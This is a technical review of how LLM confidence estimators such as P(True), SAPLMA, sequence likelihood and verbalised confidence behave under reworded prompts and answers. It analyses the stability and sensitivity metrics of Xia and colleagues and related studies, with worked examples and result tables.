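Alkaeed and colleagues reword the medical question and leave the instruction unchanged. They tested 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, nine of them adapted to medicine. The model reads the question with five options, and its confidence is the probability of the option it prefers after the five options' probabilities have been scaled to sum to 1. They measure confidence variation as the average distance from the confidence under the original wording p:

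$$\Delta C(p)=\frac{1}{|V(p)|}\sum_{p'\in V(p)}|C(p)-C(p')|$$

V(p) is the set of accepted rewordings, and C is the confidence. If the original wording gives 0.9 and three rewordings give 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, ΔC is (0 + 0.1 + 0.3)/3, or about 0.13. Unlike P-RB, ΔC compares each rewording with the original, which makes sense if a developer tuned the system on the original wording. If the original wording's confidence is an outlier, ΔC is large even when the rewordings give similar confidences.

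ΔC also includes rewordings that change the answer. If a model chooses option B before a rewording and option D after it, both with a confidence of 0.60, ΔC is 0 although the diagnosis has changed. P-RB would exclude that rewording, so it would not reflect the change either. Alkaeed and colleagues therefore add two measures of the answers themselves. Meaning-preserving variation sensitivity is the share of rewordings that change the chosen option. Worst-case instability is 1 if the model is right under some wordings of a question and wrong under others, and 0 otherwise.

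Variation in confidence was only weakly associated with changes in the prediction. A model may change its diagnosis even when its confidence barely moves, so the answers need to be tested as well as the confidence. Medical training did not reliably improve robustness. Some medically adapted models were among the most robust, but strong general models were competitive with them.

A model that assigns about 0.9 confidence to whatever answer it chooses will also have a low ΔC, even if rewording the prompt changes its answers. On one of the two datasets, a general-purpose Qwen model with 3 billion parameters had an average confidence of 0.90 with the original wording and an accuracy of 0.40. The study used models compressed to four bits per weight, so the values may differ for the uncompressed versions.

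Translation changes a prompt's wording even more, but Xia and colleagues tested only English. It also makes shifts in confidence harder to interpret, because a model may know a fact in one language and not in another. If its accuracy is lower in Swahili than in English, its average confidence should be lower too. A tester should therefore compare confidence with accuracy separately in each language, and compute P-RB only on questions where the answers agree across languages. Even on those questions, a large shift does not prove a fault, since the model may have guessed correctly in one language and known the answer in the other.

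## Measuring stability across answers that mean the same

A model that samples ten answers under one prompt often words the same answer in several ways. Whether "Concave" is correct doesn't depend on whether the model adds "lens", so both wordings should get the same confidence. Xia and colleagues measure this with A-STB. For each question i, they take the largest meaning group G_i and compute the standard deviation of the confidences in it:

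$$\text{A-STB} = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{Std}\big(\{c(y): y\in G_i\}\big)$$

If a group has three answers with confidences of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, the mean is 0.733 and the mean squared distance from it is 0.0089. The standard deviation is 0.094, so the A-STB is about 0.91. The range and the tolerance bound are the same as for P-RB.

P-RB varies the instruction, while A-STB keeps it fixed and varies only the wording of the answer. On Natural Questions, P(IK) has a P-RB of 0.96 but an A-STB of exactly 1.00, because all ten sampled answers follow the same question and instruction.

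### The effect of repeated answers

Many sampled answers are word-for-word repeats. Most estimators give identical texts the same confidence, so repeats pull the standard deviation towards zero. In the lens question from Xia and colleagues, SAPLMA gave "Concave lens" a confidence of 0.07 and "Concave" 1.00. With one answer of each kind, the A-STB would be 0.54. The published value is 0.60, which fits six answers of "Concave" and two of "Concave lens". With nine and one, it would rise to 0.72, although the gap between the two confidences would be unchanged.

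Repeated answers also affect the baseline. In the original version of the paper, random confidences had an A-STB of 0.754, but that baseline drew a new number for every answer, even a repeated one. A fairer baseline gives each distinct text one random number and reuses it whenever the text recurs. If half of the questions have ten identical answers, and the largest group for each of the others contains two wordings in a ratio of three to one, this baseline scores 0.93, about as high as some real estimators.

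A tester should compute A-STB twice, once over all sampled answers and once over distinct wordings. The first figure describes what users will see, and the second isolates the effect of wording. The tester should also report the share of questions whose largest group of answers with the same meaning contains at least two wordings.

### Results

| Estimator | A-STB, Natural Questions | A-STB, TriviaQA | A-STB, GPT-4o on four datasets |
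|---|---|---|---|
| P(IK) | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Boosted probability | 0.99 | 0.99 | – |
| Attention score | 0.99 | 0.99 | – |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Platt scaling | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Hidden score | 0.98 | 0.99 | – |
| Calib1 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| P(True) | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| SAPLMA | 0.91 | 0.89 | – |

Over all four datasets, SAPLMA ranges from 0.89 to 0.95, sequence likelihood from 0.92 to 0.94 and P(True) from 0.94 to 0.97.

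The ranking of the estimators is more trustworthy than their values. On TriviaQA, Xia and colleagues report an overall average of 0.89 for SAPLMA, but 0.99 for instruction-tuned models and 0.93 for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The overall average cannot be below both if all three figures use the same questions and formula. GPT-4o's A-STB for sequence likelihood also fell from 0.959 in the original version of the paper to 0.916 in the current one, while its P-RB, Brier score and AUROC stayed the same. Treating questions with ten identical answers differently could produce such gaps, but the cause is unclear. SAPLMA and sequence likelihood are at or near the bottom in both sets of figures.

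High stability alone does not show that a confidence estimator is good, as the perfect stability score of P(IK) illustrates. Xia and colleagues find a Kendall correlation of −0.80 between stability and sensitivity, so estimators that give similar confidence to equivalent answers also tend to give similar confidence to answers that differ in meaning. The correlation between stability and AUROC is −0.25.

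An estimator can also be stable and wrong. In the lens case, P(True) and verbalised confidence each gave 0.00 to both "Concave" and "Concave lens", although both answers are correct. Their A-STB for that question is still 1.00.

### Why SAPLMA depends on the last word

SAPLMA uses the hidden state at the answer's last token, which Xia and colleagues suspect makes its scores unstable. "Concave" and "Concave lens" end in different tokens, so the classifier receives different vectors. Adding "lens" doesn't affect whether the answer is right, since the question already mentions a lens. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites earlier work that found signals of truthfulness concentrated in the tokens of the exact answer. A probe at the last token can miss these signals when the model adds a word. SAPLMA gave "Concave lens" a low score but assigned a confidence of 1.00 to the wrong answer, "Convex", so general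 caution doesn't explain the low score.

This explanation also fits the Qwen model's answer "Luoyang", written in Latin letters or Chinese characters. SAPLMA gave one spelling a confidence of 0.00 and the other 0.92, while P(True) gave both 1.00.

The last token can't be the whole explanation, since SAPLMA's P-RB is even lower than its A-STB. A sharp decision boundary in the classifier could explain the poor P-RB, and it would also amplify the effect of changes in the answer's wording. To separate the two causes, a tester could append the same closing phrase to every answer and take the hidden state there. If A-STB barely rises, the classifier is the more likely cause.

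Other probes have held up better, but under an easier test. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes on original answers and tested them on reworded answers to new questions. The AUROC was 0.926, a drop of 7.2 per cent. In the part of the hidden state that separates correct from incorrect answers, rewording accounted for only 5.4 per cent of the variance. But each rewording added a phrase such as "To be precise" before the answer, so the last token never changed. The experiment shows that opening words do little harm, but closing words could still have a large effect.

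Rewording the question can be much more damaging. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested a direction in the hidden states that separated honest from dishonest responses with an AUROC of at least 0.9997. On reworded questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 in all five models. The test changed the questions rather than the answers, so it does not measure stability across equivalent answers, but it shows that near-perfect separation on one set of wordings is weak evidence of separation on another.

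### Why sequence likelihood depends on wording

Sequence likelihood measures the probability of one wording, but a model divides its probability among all the wordings that share a meaning. Suppose each word is one token, and a model starts its answer with "Everest" with probability 0.30, "Mount" with probability 0.30 and "K2" with probability 0.35. After "Mount", it writes "Everest" with probability 0.99.

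| Answer | Probability of this wording | Sequence likelihood | Probability of the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everest | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Mount Everest | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| K2 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The model clearly favours Everest, yet "Everest" scores below "K2". "Everest" and "Mount Everest" are equally probable. "Mount Everest" scores higher than "Everest" only because length normalisation averages its uncertain first token with an almost certain second one.

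Extra words can also lower the score. In the lens case, "Concave" had a sequence likelihood of 0.82, while "Concave lens" had 0.59, the same as the wrong answer "Convex". A probability of about 0.42 for adding "lens" would produce this drop, and that probability reflects style. Articles and punctuation have the same effect. In an example from the original version of the paper, GPT-4o's answer "ovary" scored 0.80, 0.44 and 0.60 in three wordings, which included "Ovary" and "The ovary." An answer that named the fallopian tube scored 0.75.

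Boosted probability keeps probability from being split between wordings, but in the Everest example it would give all three opening tokens 0.95, including "K2". In the lens example, it gave all three answers 1.00. Platt scaling doesn't fix this, since the correct "Concave lens" still ties with "Convex".

### Wordings the model would not choose

The A-STB of 0.99 for verbalised confidence was measured only on wordings the model tends to produce. Kim and Kang instead supplied the answers and found that, on TriviaQA, models stated a confidence 0.114 higher when a correct answer appeared in its standard form than when it appeared as the first alias on the dataset's list. If a meaning group contained the two forms in equal numbers, the A-STB would be at most 0.94.

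That gap is twice as large as the one between right and wrong answers, since the models gave the standard form of the correct answer only 0.056 more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. Familiarity plausibly explains the gap between the standard form and the alias, because the standard form matched the models' own correct answers in 77 per cent of cases and the alias matched them in 18 per cent. When a model's own correct answer was worded differently from the standard form, the model gave the two about the same confidence. A system that checks answers from a database or a second model therefore needs its own stability test, with the wordings that those sources use.

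### Remedies for unstable scores

The most direct way to fix sequence likelihood is to add up the probabilities of all wordings in a meaning group and give each wording the total. In the Everest example, both wordings then score 0.60, and "K2" keeps its 0.35. The tester has to add raw probabilities because length-normalised ones don't form a distribution. For example, the three in the table sum to 1.19. The total is a lower bound on the meaning's probability, since sampling misses some wordings.

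Sampling-based estimators reach a similar result by counting, so they are stable by construction. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* tested one, SliCK, with 16 sampled answers per question. On 1,500 short factual questions, SliCK had an AUROC of 0.825, while verbalised confidence and a version of P(True) had AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.60. Its root-mean-square calibration error was 0.25, against 0.70 or more for the other two. These results are good evidence for using several samples, but they don't isolate the benefit of grouping, because SliCK also had 16 answers per question to use.

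*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) also derives uncertainty about meaning from the model's probabilities. On professional texts, its estimates had a lower Brier score than the confidence the model printed. The estimates were stable when the text was paraphrased but changed with the order of the evidence.

A correction that takes less compute is to count the token that ends the answer. In the lens case, suppose the model writes "Concave" with a probability of 0.82, then stops with 0.55 or adds "lens" with 0.42, and stops after "lens" with 0.95. The scores become 0.67 and 0.69 instead of 0.82 and 0.59. The gap narrows to 0.02 because the score for "Concave" now includes the probability of stopping there, but other probabilities could leave a larger gap.

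The obvious change to probes is to use several token positions. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) trains a detector that learns which tokens to use, and these tend to lie in or near the exact answer. Its detection performance was on average 2 per cent better than with the last token, which was the best fixed position. The experiment did not measure stability, so it shows only that using more tokens need not make detection worse. Summarising all tokens in one number is riskier. The hidden score does this and was stable between "Concave lens" (0.77) and "Concave" (0.78), but its AUROC is only 0.61 on Natural Questions and 0.52 on TriviaQA.

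A third option is to rewrite every answer in a standard form before scoring it. Kim and Kang's results suggest using a form the model tends to produce, such as the most frequent wording in the group, and refitting the calibration afterwards. Rewriting removes the variation but doesn't show which of the original scores was right. In the lens case, SAPLMA would give all eight correct answers 1.00 if the standard form were "Concave" and 0.07 if it were "Concave lens". If a language model does the rewriting, it may also correct a wrong answer or delete a hedge, and the score would then apply to a different answer.

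Any remedy that gives every answer in a group the same score always raises A-STB to 1.00, so A-STB can't be used to tell whether the remedy worked. The tester should instead compare AUROC within questions before and after the remedy.

### Long answers

The questions in all four datasets have short factual answers. The results don't carry over to answers of a paragraph or more, because two long answers rarely mean exactly the same thing. If two answers each make ten claims and share nine, a strict judge puts them in different groups. With long answers, most groups therefore have only one member, and A-STB is undefined for most questions.

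Length-normalised sequence likelihood is also less sensitive to a single token in longer answers. If the probability of one token falls from 0.95 to 0.05, the score of a three-token answer drops by 62 per cent, but that of a 100-token answer drops by only 3 per cent. The method would therefore look more stable on long answers, because a single wrong name or date barely changes the score. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes methods that give names and rare words more weight than filler, which should counteract this effect.

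*A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025) trains a small add-on to the model that estimates how likely each claim in an output is to be false. A-STB could be extended to individual claims by matching equivalent claims across the sampled answers and taking the standard deviation of the confidence scores for each claim. The judge would then have to extract the claims as well as compare them, which would add a source of error.

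Long reasoning contains more words that could affect confidence. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) measured how strongly individual words are associated with confidence and with accuracy. For a Nemotron model, "final" scored 2.00 for confidence and 0.31 for accuracy, and "answer" scored 1.46 and −0.08. In contrast, "check" was more strongly associated with accuracy (1.83) than with confidence (0.75). These associations don't establish that the words affect confidence, because a model may write "final" more often when it has reached a clear result. A direct test would keep the conclusion fixed, add or remove such words in the reasoning, and measure how much confidence changes.

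## Measuring sensitivity to a changed answer

When a model answers "Concave" in one sample and "Convex" in another, at most one is right, and a useful estimator should usually give them different confidences. Stability doesn't measure this, since P(IK) gets a perfect stability score while giving both answers the same confidence. Xia and colleagues therefore add A-SST, which compares the difference in confidence between two meaning groups with the difference within one of them.

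The calculation starts from the meaning groups for question i. Let G_i be the largest group and H_i the smallest. The distance between two groups is the average absolute difference in confidence over all pairs with one answer from each:

$$\Delta(A,B)=\frac{1}{|A||B|}\sum_{y\in A}\sum_{y'\in B}|c(y)-c(y')|$$

A-SST subtracts the distance of the largest group from itself, takes the absolute value and averages over questions:

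$$\text{A-SST}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|\Delta(G_i,H_i)-\Delta(G_i,G_i)\big|$$

Suppose the largest group has confidences of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, and the smallest has a single answer at 0.3. The three pairs between the groups differ by 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, which average 0.433. Within the largest group, the formula uses nine ordered pairs, including each answer paired with itself. Five differ by 0 and four by 0.2, so the average difference is 0.089. The sensitivity for this question is 0.433 − 0.089 = 0.344.

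The subtraction lowers the measured sensitivity of an estimator whose confidence changes whenever the wording does, even if the meaning stays the same. Pairing answers with themselves weakens this correction. Without the three self-pairs, the second term would be 0.133 and the sensitivity 0.300.

The tester also needs a rule for choosing the largest group when groups are equal in size. If one group has confidences of 0.9 and 0.9 and another has 0.1 and 0.5, the distance between them is 0.6. Treating the first group as the largest gives a sensitivity of 0.6, while treating the second as the largest gives 0.4, because the second group has a scatter of 0.2 to subtract and the first has none.

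### Results and the proposed explanation

| Estimator | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | SciQ | PopQA | GPT-4o, four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| SAPLMA | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.10 | – |
| Calib1 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
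| Platt scaling | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Hidden score | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | – |
| Attention score | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | – |
| Boosted probability | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.07 | – |
| P(IK) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |

P(True), sequence likelihood and SAPLMA are more sensitive to a changed answer than the other estimators, whose sensitivity stays below 0.10 except for verbalised confidence on GPT-4o. The usual scores predict this ranking poorly. Sensitivity has a Kendall correlation of 0.26 with AUROC and 0.21 with ECE; the latter means that estimators with a larger calibration error tend to be slightly more sensitive. Its correlation with robustness is −0.47.

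Xia and colleagues suggest that an estimator is more sensitive to the answer if it uses information closer to the generated text. P(IK) never uses the answer, so changing the answer has no effect on it. SAPLMA uses the answer's last token, and P(True) and sequence likelihood come directly from the model's output probabilities, without rescaling. Xia and colleagues cite Eusebi and colleagues (2026) in support, who found that information about correctness builds up gradually while the model generates.

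This explanation accounts for the top three estimators and for P(IK), but not for the ones in between. Boosted probability also comes directly from the distributions at the answer's tokens, yet its sensitivity is as low as 0.01. The model states its verbalised confidence after the complete answer, and the hidden and attention scores include the answer's tokens, but none of the three averages more than 0.08 on any dataset. An estimator clearly needs access to the answer, but how it uses the answer seems to matter at least as much. Boosted probability gives nearly the same score to every plausible token, and the hidden score summarises the whole sequence, which dilutes the answer's effect. Xia and colleagues suspect that short answers contribute little to the text that Calib1 classifies.

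### The wrong answer with full confidence

A-SST uses only absolute differences, so it doesn't depend on which answer gets the higher confidence. Replacing every confidence c with 1 − c leaves A-SST, P-RB and A-STB unchanged, so an estimator and its opposite score the same on all three measures. The same replacement would lower an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.20.

This can fail badly, as with the question about which lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle. The correct answer is a concave lens.

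| Estimator | "Convex" (wrong) | "Concave lens" | "Concave" | Published A-SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| P(True) | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| SAPLMA | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| Hidden score | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| Calib1 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| Platt scaling | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.04 |
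| P(IK) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Verbalised confidence was 1.00 for the wrong answer, "Convex", and 0 for the correct one, "Concave", yet its stability and sensitivity are both 1.00, the best possible values. A system that picked the answer with the highest confidence would pick "Convex" if it used verbalised confidence, P(True), the hidden score or Calib1. Only sequence likelihood and its rescaled version gave "Concave" a higher confidence than "Convex".

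In another case, P(True) also had a sensitivity of 1.00, but for a good reason. A Qwen model was asked for the capital of Cao Wei, a third-century Chinese state. It answered Luoyang in two scripts and also gave a different answer. P(True) was 1.00 for Luoyang in both scripts and 0.00 for the other answer.

Two cases are too few to show how often confidence is higher for a wrong answer than for a correct answer to the same question. A pooled AUROC can't show this either, because it may reflect only the difficulty of the questions.

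### How Platt scaling lowers sensitivity

On SciQ, a set of science questions, sequence likelihood has a sensitivity of 0.17, which Platt scaling reduces to 0.04 by squeezing the scores closer together. The AUROC is 0.68 both before and after scaling, and a system that chooses the most confident of several answers would make the same choice either way.

The same squeezing raises stability from 0.92 to 0.98, which means that the average standard deviation inside the largest group falls from 0.08 to 0.02. Dividing sensitivity by this deviation gives a ratio of about 2 before and after scaling. Rounding makes the second ratio uncertain, but the results for GPT-4o have three decimals and allow a better check:

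| Estimator, GPT-4o | A-SST | Within-group deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.226 | 0.012 | 19 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.109 | 0.015 | 7.3 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.216 | 0.084 | 2.6 |
| Platt scaling | 0.047 | 0.018 | 2.6 |
| Calib1 | 0.091 | 0.040 | 2.3 |

P(True) and sequence likelihood look almost equally sensitive in the first column, but P(True) varies far less between equivalent answers. Verbalised confidence ranks above sequence likelihood once this variation is taken into account. Sensitivity and stability probably have a strong negative correlation at least partly because spreading the scores out increases sensitivity and reduces stability.

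The ratio is undefined (0/0) for P(IK), and it depends heavily on a few questions for any estimator with very little within-group variation. The published stability and sensitivity values also cover different questions, so a tester with the raw data should compute both on the same ones.

Another remedy is to replace each confidence with its percentile among all answers in the test and compute A-SST from the percentiles. Then any rescaling that keeps the order, including Platt scaling with a positive slope, leaves the result unchanged.

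Rescaling can improve an estimator's confidences even when it lowers their sensitivity. On TriviaQA, Platt scaling cut the ECE of sequence likelihood from 0.28 to 0.10 and its sensitivity from 0.20 to 0.05. If answers with confidences of 0.59 and 0.82 are almost equally likely to be right, bringing those confidences closer together makes them more accurate. Conversely, exaggerating the differences between confidences, for example by rounding each one to 0 or 1, can raise A-SST.

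### Answers that deserve equal confidence

Like robustness, sensitivity is measured as an average but also has a strict definition. Xia and colleagues call an estimator sensitive if any two answers with different meanings receive confidences more than ε apart. This condition is too strong, because even an oracle that knows which answers are correct fails it for every ε. If a model answers the lens question with "Convex" and "Bifocal", both are wrong, so the oracle gives both a confidence of 0.

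There are other exceptions besides wrong answers. If the available evidence supports two birth years equally well, an estimator should give both the same confidence. Some questions, such as "What is the name of a moon of Jupiter?", also have several correct answers with different meanings.

This problem does not appear in the simulation with the four artificial estimators because the simulation treats all wrong answers to a question as having the same meaning. Every comparison is therefore between a right and a wrong answer, and the oracle scores 1.00. In a real test, the oracle's A-SST equals the share of questions on which exactly one of the two compared groups is right. If both groups are wrong for 40 per cent of the questions and exactly one is right for the rest, the oracle scores 0.60, even though it is the best possible estimator.

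The ceiling therefore depends on how often the model is right, so comparing A-SST between datasets or models is risky. This may explain SAPLMA's results on PopQA, where it has the highest AUROC of all ten estimators (0.88) but a sensitivity of only 0.10, less than half its sensitivity on SciQ. The models are least accurate on PopQA, so both compared answers are probably wrong more often there. A good estimator would give both answers low confidence, which would reduce its measured sensitivity. Xia and colleagues don't report the confidences for such pairs by dataset, so this explanation is a guess.

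### Scatter that counts as sensitivity

The outer absolute value in the formula also causes a problem when confidence varies more inside the largest group than between the groups. The difference is then negative, and the absolute value turns it into a positive contribution.

SAPLMA did this on the lens question. Its stability of 0.60 is consistent with six samples of "Concave", two of "Concave lens" and two of "Convex". With those counts, the distance between the groups is 0.23, entirely because "Concave lens" scored 0.07, and the distance inside the largest group is 0.35. The formula turns the difference of −0.12 into a sensitivity of 0.12, even though SAPLMA gave "Convex" and "Concave" the same confidence. The published sensitivity of 0.23 matches the distance between the groups, with nothing subtracted. The same is true of the published 0.17 for sequence likelihood, which should be 0.09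 by the definition. The published values for the two other cases fit the full formula.

A reversed difference can add at most 0.125 to a question's score. It reaches this limit when three quarters of the largest group have a confidence of 1, one quarter have 0, and the smallest group has 1. SAPLMA comes close to this worst case on the lens question.

Chance can also produce a positive difference, for instance when a random estimator gives the largest group mostly ones and the smallest group a zero. Because of the absolute value, negative differences add to the score instead of cancelling positive ones. In the simulation, the random estimator scores 0.18, the same as P(True) on SciQ and more than sequence likelihood on Natural Questions. Removing the outer absolute value would lower its expected score to about 0.06, and also excluding the self-pairs would lower it to exactly 0.

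Sequence likelihood may still be better than chance, because the random estimator gives only zeros and ones, which makes its confidences vary much more. The random estimator's within-group deviation is 0.28, compared with 0.08 for sequence likelihood on SciQ. Random scores with the smaller spread would have a sensitivity of about 0.05, well below the observed 0.17. A tester can obtain a proper chance level by shuffling the confidences among the distinct answers to each question and recomputing A-SST several times.

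### The lower bound

Xia and colleagues also prove a minimum for A-SST. If an estimator is sensitive with tolerance ε and stable with the same tolerance, then

$$\text{A-SST}>\frac{\varepsilon}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|G_i|}$$

The distance between the groups exceeds ε, and the distance inside a group of n answers is at most ε(n − 1)/n, because each answer is also paired with itself, at a difference of 0. Subtracting the second distance from the first therefore leaves more than ε/n. For ε = 0.1 and largest groups of eight answers, this bound is 0.0125. Nearly every result in the table exceeds it, apart from P(IK)'s, so the bound is almost useless for judging an estimator.

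The proof is more generous than it needs to be. It lets every pair of different answers in a group lie ε apart, which is impossible for three or more numbers in an interval of length ε. The average distance is greatest when half of the answers are at each end of the interval, and it is then ε/2. The bound therefore improves to

$$\text{A-SST}>\frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

For ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.05. The hidden score, the attention score, boosted probability and Platt scaling do not exceed it on most datasets, so they can't satisfy both conditions on every question. But an oracle can't either if some questions have two wrong answers. A value above the bound may come from a few questions with very large differences.

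### Splitting the comparisons by correctness

Xia and colleagues partly addressed such objections by labelling a representative answer from each of the two groups for correctness. They then computed A-SST separately for pairs with the same label and pairs with different labels.

| Estimator | Same label | Different labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.231 | 0.347 | +0.116 |
| SAPLMA | 0.170 | 0.270 | +0.100 |
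| Sequence likelihood | 0.183 | 0.200 | +0.017 |
| Calib1 | 0.067 | 0.083 | +0.016 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.084 | 0.089 | +0.006 |
| Hidden score | 0.040 | 0.046 | +0.006 |
| Attention score | 0.028 | 0.033 | +0.005 |
| Platt scaling | 0.039 | 0.043 | +0.004 |
| P(IK) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Boosted probability | 0.029 | 0.014 | −0.015 |

For P(True) and SAPLMA, confidence differs more when one answer is right and the other wrong, which supports the idea that their sensitivity is related to correctness. For sequence likelihood, more than nine tenths of the sensitivity remains when both answers are right or both are wrong, so most of it reflects something else, such as how common each wording is. Even for P(True), two thirds remains.

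A difference in confidence between two wrong answers isn't always an error, since one may be a better guess than the other. But the split still uses absolute differences, so P(True) on the lens question would count towards the 0.347 even though it gave the wrong answer higher confidence.

The two columns also don't match the main results. An average over all questions would have to lie between the averages of the two parts, but the overall average for verbalised confidence is 0.057, below both 0.084 and 0.089, and the one for boosted probability is 0.037, above both of its values. The split must therefore cover a different selection of questions or weight them differently, so small differences such as +0.006 are weak evidence.

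In a second check, Xia and colleagues compared the largest group with all the remaining answers instead of only the smallest group. The averages were almost the same: 0.227 instead of 0.228 for P(True), 0.178 instead of 0.180 for SAPLMA, and 0.171 instead of 0.182 for sequence likelihood. Some agreement is inevitable because the two comparisons are identical whenever a question has only two groups.

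On a single question, the measured sensitivity can depend heavily on which other answer is used for comparison. For the chess tournament question, P(True) gave the four distinct answers scores of 0.05, 0.87, 0.04 and 0.01. The published sensitivity is 0.03 because the last answer, at 0.01, was the smallest group. If the answer at 0.87 had been the smallest group, the sensitivity would have been about 0.82. Using all other answers is the better default because it avoids an arbitrary choice when several groups contain only one answer.

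### Supplying a different answer on purpose

Sampling limits A-SST to answers the model produced and to questions on which its samples disagree. A tester can avoid both limits by supplying two answers to each question, one known in advance to be right and the other known to be wrong. This also works for questions on which the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

Kim and Kang tested how verbalised confidence changes when the answer changes. They placed an answer after the marker "Guess:" in the model's reply and let the model write only the probability. For plausible wrong answers, they used another model's mistakes on the same questions. The correct reference answer got more confidence than the mistake in 32 per cent of 12,540 pairs, the same in 46 per cent and less in 22 per cent. If ties count as half, the model ranked the correct answer higher in 55 per cent of pairs, compared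 with 50 per cent for guessing.

On average, the correct answer got 0.056 more confidence than the wrong one. The gap was between 0.074 and 0.076 on TriviaQA, SciQ and TruthfulQA, but only 0.022 on MMLU, a set of exam questions. On TriviaQA, changing the wording from the standard form to the first alias reversed the gap, and the wrong answer got 0.019 more confidence than the right one.

Some of the answers marked wrong might have been acceptable, so Kim and Kang looked at 412 pairs in which the benchmark itself listed the other model's answer as a wrong option. The correct answer's advantage rose only to 0.083, which means labelling errors can't explain most of the weak sensitivity.

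The supplied answers had some effect on the models' stated confidence. When Kim and Kang inserted the answer to an unrelated question, confidence averaged 0.183, compared with 0.761 for plausible mistakes. They used unrelated answers mainly on easier questions, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is far too large for that to matter much. Verbalised confidence can therefore be low for an answer of the wrong kind, such as a date where the question asks for a river, yet differ little between one river and another. A test that uses only absurd wrong answers would greatly overstate how sensitive verbalised confidence is to a changed answer.

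Models find it especially hard to detect their own mistakes. On 9,359 questions that a model had answered incorrectly, it gave its own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and 0.008 more than the correct answer. Showing such a model the correct answer next to its own would usually not help it switch.

Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, call the same failure answer-independence and consider it a main cause of overconfidence. They asked models to rate correct and incorrect answers and compared the resulting distributions over confidence values using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. Most divergences were close to 0, with a long tail of larger ones, so the answer usually had little effect on the confidence but sometimes mattered. They also examined which parts of the input influenced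 the stated confidence and found that the answer tokens had less influence than the question tokens.

In their slides, Wang and Stengel-Eskin offer a different explanation, suggestibility, where an uncertain model accepts a claim because somebody has presented it. Their example is a model that states 90 per cent confidence in each of two birth years for the same person.

Seo and colleagues propose fixing this by fine-tuning the model on pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. According to Papernotes' summary of *ADVICE*, the training combines three losses, including one based on the divergence between the two confidence distributions and one that requires a margin between them. The margin is needed because divergence has the same weakness as A-SST, in that a model could satisfy it by always preferring the wrong answer. According to the summary, the ECE of a Gemma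 model with 9 billion parameters fell from 21.9 to 6.2 per cent on TriviaQA, while its accuracy held up.

An overconfident model can lower its ECE by reducing every confidence it states, so the lower ECE alone doesn't show that confidence now depends on the answer. A more direct test is to compare the model's confidence in right and wrong answers to new questions. The wrong answers should come from a source not used in training, in case the model has learned to recognise how the training pairs were written.

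### The same answer from a different speaker

A supplied answer has to appear somewhere in the conversation, and its place affects the confidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models exactly the same answers in two positions, once in the assistant's message, as if the model had written them, and once in the user's message. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU and had the model rate each of the four options in turn, so the "own" answers were mostly ones that the model would not have chosen. The table shows how much higher each figure was when the answer appeared as the model's own:

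| Method | Confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | +0.158 | +0.098 | +0.088 |
| Stated percentage | +0.181 | +0.179 | +0.195 |
| Stated phrase, "very low" to "very high" | +0.268 | +0.261 | +0.252 |

Confidence rose in all 18 combinations of model and method. The effect ranged from 0.015 for stated percentages with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.461 for phrases with the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

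Who gives an answer doesn't affect whether it is right, so this is a failure of robustness. It matters for sensitivity tests because the shift in confidence can be larger than the effect a tester is looking for. The average shift in stated percentages is about three times the advantage that Kim and Kang found for correct answers, although the models and most of the questions differ. A tester who puts the model's own answer in the assistant's message and the rival answer in the user's message would mostly measure the effect of position. Kim and Kang avoided this by placing every answer in the model's reply, but that may have raised confidence in all of the answers, including the wrong ones.

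Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also provide evidence of answer-independence. Exactly one of the four options is right, so a model that stated 100 per cent for every option would have an ECE of 0.75. The stated percentages came close to that, with an ECE of 0.68 for the Qwen model with 30 billion parameters and 0.71 for the Gemma model with 4 billion. For the same Qwen model, P(True) had an ECE of 0.19, which fits the higher sensitivity of P(True) in Xia and colleagues' results.

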